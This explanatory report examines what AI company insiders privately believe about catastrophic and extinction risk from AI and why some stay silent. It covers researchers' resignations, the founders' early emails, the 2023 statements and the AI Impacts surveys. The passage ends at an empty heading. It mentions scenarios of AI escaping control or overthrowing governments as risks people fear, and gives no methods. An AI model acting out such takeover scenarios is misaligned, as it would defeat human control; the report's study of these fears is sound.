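# What AI industry insiders believe about AI risk, and why some do not say it publicly

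## Who the insiders are and how their private views can be known

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), resigned and announced that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterward, in September 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Another employee wrote that Coxon's claim was what they had all been saying. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Straits Times, reports both messages.

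The remark suggests that many people inside the company shared a fear with each other and mostly kept it from everyone else. It raises the questions of how many of the people who build, fund and run advanced AI think it could cause a catastrophe, and why some of those who think so do not say it publicly. Both questions are hard to answer because people in this industry have reasons to hide worry and also reasons to feign it.

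### The people and their worries

Insiders are the researchers and other employees, executives, board members and major investors who build, run or fund advanced AI. Most of those in this report work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk is the chance that it causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would probably recover from it.

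People who estimate the risk from AI rarely use the same definition of disaster. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks speaks in the same article of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". A survey by the research group AI Impacts, described in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, asked about extinction or a permanent and severe weakening of humanity. Two researchers with identical fears could therefore give different numbers. The numbers are also less precise than they sound, because nobody has measured the risk the way an engineer measures the failure rate of a part. Axios' *AI's extinction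 debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10% "p(doom)", slang for a personal estimate of the odds of disaster, can be a lab's shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

Insiders also differ by job, and the views of one group are poor evidence about another. Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks chose to work on the danger, so their alarm is not very surprising. Coxon worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. In TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he also contrasts the two companies he had worked for, saying that many at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it and race anyway.

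Accounts of executives' views conflict. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Yet in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Both could be true. Marks may have had senior scientists in mind, and an executive can fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in the abstract while underrating a problem in the newest model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has for his part questioned whether newer employees join for the right reasons, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026).

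There is less evidence of what investors privately believe. Roy Bahat, who heads the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, told the New York Times that sober researchers inside the labs now sound terrified, but he was describing their fear, which leaves his own view unclear. Chief executives outside AI, whose companies buy the technology or compete with it, are not insiders in the sense used here, but they are a useful comparison. There is little evidence of their private views. TheWrap reported that more than 100 tech companies joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon in an open letter in late August 2026 on preparing for superintelligence, but a company's signature is very weak evidence of what its leader believes.

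The dangers that come up most are the use of AI for attacks or crime, loss of control over systems that act against human interests, mass job loss, and the concentration of power in whoever owns the systems. A person can be open about one and silent on another. Amodei forecast in May 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within one to five years, but that forecast alone doesn't show whether he fears extinction. Different worries are also easily confused. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and its power to manipulate users, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered both resignations as part of a single wave of departures over safety.

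The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed people in Silicon Valley's AI circles off the record and found that many researchers expect mass job displacement and that some think their technology might kill everyone. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Sun, she also met a researcher who considered superintelligent AIs more deserving of a future than humans. Sun does not think this view is common in the labs, but it shows that an insider can expect humanity to lose its place without worrying about it.

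### Four combinations of belief and speech

Private belief here means what a person thinks, as far as anyone can infer it from anonymous answers, internal messages, sworn evidence or actions that involve personal sacrifice. Public messaging is what a person or company tells the press, customers, lawmakers, courts or investors. Combining the two gives four possibilities.

Some insiders voice their worries publicly. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Two months later, he argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that, on the current path, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, which separates his opinion from OpenAI's public messaging.

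Others are worried but silent, like an Anthropic employee who agreed with Coxon in a chat but had never said so outside it. Some are only partly silent. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei was among them, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the signatory list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. Wanting the means to slow down is a milder position than expecting a disaster. Coxon also described executives and senior researchers who choose measured words for the press but express fear in private. How much of this was ever secret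 is open to dispute. Gizmodo found the reaction to Coxon's posts baffling and pointed out that, by his own account, he had revealed nothing hidden about what the industry's leaders believe.

A third group is unworried and silent. An engineer who works on making a chatbot faster and regards extinction as science fiction has little reason to discuss it. Coxon's complaint about OpenAI staff may describe people like this. He treats them as people who have failed to absorb the stakes, but some may have considered the argument and found it weak.

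The last possibility is an insider who warns about AI risk without being worried about it. A salesman might talk up the danger because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful, or because he hopes for rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. This example is hypothetical, since such a person would be unlikely to admit it, but the suspicion is reasonable. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, grants that critics can fairly accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to their own advantage). Newton thinks the warnings deserve attention, and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of a filmed interview that they should absolutely distrust what she says, because the lab pays her. Punto Informatico, in *Superintelligenza artificiale*, considered this the most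 honest answer to the charge of marketing.

Public statements alone cannot show which insiders are worried about AI risk. Worried and unworried insiders look the same to outsiders when both keep quiet, and a sincere warning sounds just like a cynical one.

### Ranking the evidence on private belief

Six kinds of evidence help show what insiders privately believe. In rough order of weight, they are anonymous surveys, personal sacrifices, leaked messages, sworn testimony, statements people make after leaving their jobs, and unnamed sources in the press. Surveys come first because only a survey of a defined group can measure what share of insiders are worried, though a bad survey belongs last. Personal sacrifices are the best evidence of whether a particular person is sincere.

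**Anonymous surveys.** Anonymity makes it easier for insiders to be candid but harder to know who is answering. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works for employee protections, has to manage both in its survey of staff at six frontier labs. The survey tracks no IP addresses and lets respondents skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep impostors out, AIWI recruits through selected channels, asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and finally checks the replies for contradictions. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, an inconsistency that employees worried about being identified would notice.

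A poll's wording can make its results less reliable than impostors among the respondents do. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported a poll by a marketing firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who once failed to challenge a flattering accuracy figure counts the same as one who fears extinction. Someone who says nothing in a meeting may also still talk to the press, and someone who speaks up in a meeting may not. The 82% figure is therefore close to useless for learning what insiders believe about AI risk or why some do not say it publicly.

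The results of even a careful survey depend on who replies. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its December 2024 survey did so, according to Smartmania, and nobody can be sure whether the worried or the dismissive were more likely to ignore the request. Collections of interviews should not be read as surveys. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) warns that everyone interviewed was already at least somewhat persuaded of existential risk. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former lab employees in 2026, including Phuong, and had released 12 of the interviews when Smartmania described the project. Only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented.

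A costly signal is evidence of what someone believes because it would be expensive for anyone who did not mean it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is still a costly signal.

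Coxon's case is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because he gave up shares he did not yet own, while Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he said he quit two months before his shares would have vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

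A sacrifice is much better evidence that someone is sincere than that he is right. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what competitive pressure would do later. Sacrifices are also rare, and they are easier for people who can bear the loss. People who stay in their jobs may also be worried. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He stays because he believes his work lowers that chance. Companies can make sacrifices too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security, but a business might accept such a delay because it fears theft or lawsuits.

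Leaked messages are useful evidence because people write to colleagues without a reporter in mind, but the context is often missing. The Straits Times places the remarks about Coxon in a company chat viewed by the New York Times, while The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which carries the same story, describes a group chat among workers. If the employer could read the channel, the writers were bolder than they seem. Old messages also may not reflect a person's current views. In Slack messages from his years at OpenAI, Amodei suggested that immersive video games might calm political unrest over lost jobs. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal profile behind the story does not establish whether he still supports the idea. He has since published proposals such as wage insurance.

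Insiders also speak with their colleagues in mind. Axios reports that every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. At a company that chooses its staff this way, employees may be more comfortable sounding worried about AI risk.

Insiders who testify under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can press them for detail. But they answer only what they are asked, usually after long preparation, and lawyers in a case about corporate structure may never ask about catastrophe. Other court papers also get mistaken for testimony. Fortune reported that twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Such a brief is an argument from people who are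 not parties to the case, and it deserves the same weight as an open letter from former staff.

**Statements made after leaving.** People who have resigned can no longer be fired, but a contract may still restrict what they say. Those who leave in protest also differ from those who stay, and much of what they report about colleagues is hearsay. Coxon told WIRED that people at Anthropic spoke of "crunch time" for humanity and that he was quoting them literally, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His account is more credible because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, backed it under their own names. Their support makes it very likely that some senior staff hold this view, but it doesn't show what proportion do, especially since both men work on safety.

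Unnamed sources come last because readers can check almost nothing about them. Mills drew on more than two dozen people to report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of those people thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Readers can't tell how many of them were safety researchers, or whether "many" means fifty employees or a thousand. For comparison, 863 people from the two companies had signed Pacing the Frontier that July.

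Insiders often have credible reasons to want anonymity. One job applicant would describe Anthropic's interview to Axios only anonymously, for fear of losing future work. The practice is also common. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. But anonymity also lets sources exaggerate without risk to themselves, and claims can sound more certain when others repeat them. In October 2026 Axios reported that top AI executives were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) presented this as an event the executives expect. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable.

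## What founders and researchers said about the danger up to 2023

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI described AI as a threat to human survival before either company had anything to sell. What they wrote between 2011 and 2017 is unusually good evidence of what they believed, because they had far less money at stake than they do now and wrote some of it in emails they did not expect strangers to read. Most AI researchers in those years thought machines as capable as people were too far off to worry about.

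### DeepMind and its ethics board

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011 he answered emailed questions from Alexander Kruel, who was asking experts about the risks from AI. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

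Kruel also asked how likely human extinction was if someone built AI badly. Legg replied that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that this could mean within a million years. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said he didn't know, offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The range is wide and the question assumed that the AI was badly built, but one of DeepMind's founders had said for publication that he could not rule out a 50% chance of extinction in that case.

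Legg thought too few people were aware of the danger, but he saw a risk in spreading the word. He wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what risks it might bring. AGI means AI that can do practically any mental task a human can. He wanted to see how applicants reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer at the time, said conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Legg was fairly hopeful by then, and gave a 70% chance that he and others would work out by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend.

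Hassabis was also warning people early, by his own account. In Readly's *The control key* (2023), he recalls visiting Elon Musk's rocket factory after the two met at a conference in 2012. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war, an asteroid or a collapse of civilisation struck the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Hassabis gave this account more than a decade later, so it is weaker evidence than Legg's written answers.

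When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. If he was right, the founders gave up money for oversight, which would suggest that their concern was sincere.

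The board is weaker evidence of a fear of extinction in particular. Tallinn's example of why such boards matter was an arms race in autonomous weapons. Hassabis also had another reason to bargain for limits on Google. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind use Google's cash and computing power without losing control of its own work. Outsiders did connect the board to extinction at the time. Bianca Bosker of The Huffington Post pointed to Legg's 2011 interview as a possible explanation for it, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*

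DeepMind then said almost nothing about the board, which the public learned of only through a leak. In January 2016 Hassabis told a press conference that the board had met, discussed confidential matters and so far served mainly to educate its own members. A year later the company still refused to name them. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that AI could destroy humanity, defended the secrecy, arguing that a board concerned with long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, suggests a more practical reason for caution. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of the safety board at SpaceX and, as Hassabis saw it, then used them to double-cross him by backing OpenAI.

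### Altman's warning and the founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

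Altman argued that a system with almost any goal could use resources that people rely on, and might wipe people out in the process without caring about them either way. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because bacteria get in the way of our plans, not because we wish them ill. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought progress could look slow for years and then accelerate suddenly once software began improving itself.

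In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology. He wanted a new US agency to monitor companies' capabilities. He suggested requiring that development beyond a certain point happen only on computers cut off from any network, and that a human approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would stop anything except accidental errors. He wrote that machine intelligence might solve many of humanity's problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case".

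A cynic could point to another line, in which Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He had no AI company in February 2015, but three months later he proposed starting one. He also thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, so he was not predicting that it would kill his readers soon.

Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The acknowledgement doesn't show that Amodei agreed with the drafts, but it makes it hard to argue that he took up the subject only when he had a company to promote.

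Altman was as blunt in person, saying at an event in June 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). The remark sounds like a joke, but in the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think humanity would go extinct.

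*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Altman's emails to Musk from the same months, made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's 2024 blog posts. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Fear of the technology became a reason to build it, and critics have since argued that this reasoning sped up the race.

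The founders planned for danger in some detail. In June Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

Altman and Musk were also careful about when and how to raise the subject publicly. Altman had been planning a public letter on regulation, and in June he suggested holding it until the new lab was under way. He could then present it as something he had been thinking about while doing the work, and he suspected more people would support it by then. He offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

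Recruitment also influenced the launch announcement. Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk in November that he did not want to "pull any punches" but that the message had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk wanted it to appeal more to the general public. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted in December promise to benefit humanity and spread the power of AI widely. Neither draft mentions extinction, though Altman had called AI the greatest threat to humanity ten months earlier. They may have left out such a warning because many of the researchers they wanted would have found it absurd.

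Private and public reasoning differed most clearly on openness. In December 2015 Musk told an interviewer "we want AI to be widespread". An unnamed correspondent soon wrote to him that publishing everything might increase the danger, and pointed to an essay, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted as *Should AI Be Open*, that compares the idea to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered privately in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

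OpenAI was open about part of this view. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for WIRED's fact checker, and Musk approved it. Brockman wrote that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but he did not mention recruitment.

### What the lawsuit added

The case went to trial in 2026, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes exhibits that date back to OpenAI's earliest days. They add little about how likely the founders thought extinction was. Most of the eleven exhibits that The Tech Emails Files lists are about money, control and the falling-out between Musk and Altman.

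The founders' private emails show that they worried a great deal about the wrong person controlling AI, as well as about nobody being able to control it. In one email Sutskever tells Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." Musk had written to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had a non-negotiable condition. They wanted an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

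Musk also distrusted Google because its co-founder, Larry Page, reportedly considered it "speciesist" to try to prevent AI from replacing humanity. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites multiple independent accounts of private conversations in which Page expressed this view. If these accounts are accurate, Page accepted that AI could end humanity and was not troubled by it.

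The emails are limited evidence of what Altman believed, because he was trying to win over Musk, who was already known for his fear of AI. But Altman had published his blog posts months before the first of these emails, which makes it less likely that he was only flattering a donor. Obsolete bets that what the founders of the leading labs said a decade ago was close to what they really thought. It also quotes an unnamed employee of one lab who had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found the concern genuine. One anonymous employee is thin support for that bet, but the dated writings also support it.

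The founders were sincere, but they were not good forecasters. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing theorem. Neither had happened by 2020. He also wrote that in as little as four years, with the right algorithm, there could be a real chance of running an experiment overnight and "waking up to AGI". He was asking for far more computing power at the time, which may have encouraged his optimism.

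### Why most researchers were not worried

In March 2015, a month after Altman's first post, Andrew Ng gave the best-known reply to such warnings. Ng had led Google's deep learning project and was then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

Ng allowed that people might invent a dangerous machine in hundreds of years. He compared the problem to overcrowding on Mars, which might happen one day, but which nobody could usefully work on before anyone had set foot there. He also saw no clear path from software that was getting better at particular tasks to machines with a will of their own. He thought talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that automation would soon threaten.

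Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later replied that if humanity were already putting huge resources into moving everyone to Mars, it would be reasonable to ask what people were going to breathe. He and Ng disagree mostly about timing and about whether early work can help. Ng's position was reasonable if human-level AI was centuries away and would look nothing like the systems of 2015, but much weaker if the labs were on a direct path to it.

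Most researchers agreed with Ng about the timing and, according to TIME, dismissed Legg's forecast. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Legg recalls that both thought he was "pretty crazy". In 2015, Altman had complained that many people accepted that superhuman AI would be very dangerous but assumed it would never come or was very far off. He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". His complaint suggests that much of the field's calm came from long forecasts, and that researchers who thought this way could become alarmed just by expecting superhuman AI sooner.

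Some technology executives went further and dismissed the danger itself. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". He considered such a disaster much less likely than one caused by disease or violence. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped".

Zuckerberg had business reasons to say so. According to *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Obsolete cites, Zuckerberg tried at a 2014 meeting to get Musk to tone down his warnings because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. This doesn't show that he secretly shared Musk's fear, since he would also have had reason to want the warnings to stop if he thought they were false.

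### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and no leading lab announced a pause.

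The signatures do not clearly show how much the signers feared AI. The letter cited propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control over civilisation, so people could sign it for different reasons. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month and stood to gain if his rivals paused. But he had also been warning about AI for years, so his concern may still have been sincere.

Hinton left Google at the start of May. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He then said on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, not so that he could attack the company, which he said had acted "very responsibly".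 He also said that he was 75 and that it was time to retire.

By his own account, he held back without any threat from his employer. He was one of the most respected scientists in the field and could easily have done without his job, but he still felt that he could not speak freely while he had it. He changed his mind about the danger only in early 2023, so he had not held back for long, and his earlier lack of public alarm was genuine. Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, and TIME reported that both men now expected human-level AI within five to twenty years.

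On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of the three leading labs, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed it. So did Hinton, Bengio, Legg, Sutskever, Ibrahim, Bill Gates and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

Ng, Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not sign. Neither did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. Nadella told WIRED the following month that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", so Microsoft's two most senior technology leaders appeared to disagree.

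The signatures on the statement made it much harder to say that only outsiders and eccentrics believed extinction from AI was a serious possibility. A signature shows that someone was willing to be associated with that claim, but not how likely they thought extinction was. Ibrahim, who signed, would only tell Royle (2026) in August 2026 that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing (*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Amodei, who also signed, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

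The people who ran the labs also risked little by signing. The sentence did not require them to slow down, publish anything or accept any law, and all three companies went on building more powerful systems. Their employees risked even less once the boss had signed. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity, which is far stronger evidence of sincerity than signing this statement.

A missing name is even harder to interpret. LeCun and Ng had publicly explained why they disagreed, so their absence is consistent with disbelief. Others may not have been invited, may have disliked the comparison with nuclear war, or may have had lawyers who advised against signing. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, did not sign. When an interviewer on *Good Morning America* asked him about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question.

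## What surveys find about how many insiders are worried

Nobody has published a representative survey of people who work at frontier labs. The best substitutes are surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. About half of those who answered the most recent one put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. Some of these respondents are insiders, but many are academics who have never worked for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

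### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers at 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

Some of these researchers were asked to estimate the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people might survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half answered 5% or less, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which made the mean about three times the median.

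In other wordings, AI Impacts asked some respondents only about the next 100 years and asked every respondent a separate question about extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 38% to 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the median answer was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other.

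AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six major venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Of these, 2,052 (10%) responded, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

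The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose slightly, to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when only a few people change their answers. On one of the 2023 questions, 51% of respondents had already given a chance of at least 10%.

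Campaigners sometimes simplify the result. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered disempowerment, so the answers could include researchers who expected everyone to survive under the permanent control of machines.

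AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' forecasts have moved closer in every survey:

| Answers collected | Respondents | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers until then, although far more people had answered one in 2023.

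If Altman was right in 2015 that long forecasts kept researchers calm, shorter ones should have made them more worried. The 2024 results fit this only loosely, because the expected date moved five years closer but the mean estimated probability of disaster rose by only about two percentage points.

The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. Researchers estimated that machines could take over every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, which suggests that many researchers have no settled view of when machines will overtake people. Answers about extinction varied less with the wording.

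The respondents' jobs also limit what the survey can show about insiders. A doctoral student who works on medical scans counts as much as a researcher who trains the largest models. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier labs, because those labs now publish less at the venues it recruits from. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the estimates, because people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid frontier labs or may join one to make the technology safer.

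### Who answers

If worried researchers were more likely to reply than others, the 2024 survey overstates how worried the field is.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the survey and 250 of them are worried. A fifth of the worried people reply, but only a tenth of the others do. The organisers get 50 replies from worried people and 75 from the rest. Because 50 of the 125 replies come from worried people, they conclude that 40% are worried, when the true share is 25%.

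The same calculation works in reverse. Let *p* be the true share of people who are worried, and assume that they are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The share of worried people among the replies, *s*, is then:

*s* = 2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If the survey finds that 40% are worried, *s* is 0.4, and the true share follows:

0.4 × (1 + *p*) = 2*p*

0.4 = 1.6*p*

*p* = 0.25

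With the same correction, the 51% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster in the 2024 survey would become about 34%. The true share would be about 26% if worried people were three times as likely as others to reply, and about 68% if they were half as likely. Even a strong bias towards worried people would leave a large minority who see a serious risk.

Some evidence suggests that sceptics declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts framed the questions in its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. If many others did the same, the results would overrepresent people who take the idea of extinction seriously.

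But it is hard to see why worried people would be two or three times as likely to reply. AI Impacts presented the survey as one about progress in AI, which gave worried people no special reason to open the invitation. About 95% of those who answered any of the 2023 questions reached the end, so few people quit at the questions on extinction. AI Impacts also found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But it could not make the most important comparison, between the views of people who replied and the views of people who did not.

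Selection could also skew results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These respondents might still report serious concern, since someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may also think it more dangerous.

Selection effects can be large when people choose to attend an event about the danger. Before one such event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

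### Risk, worry and policy

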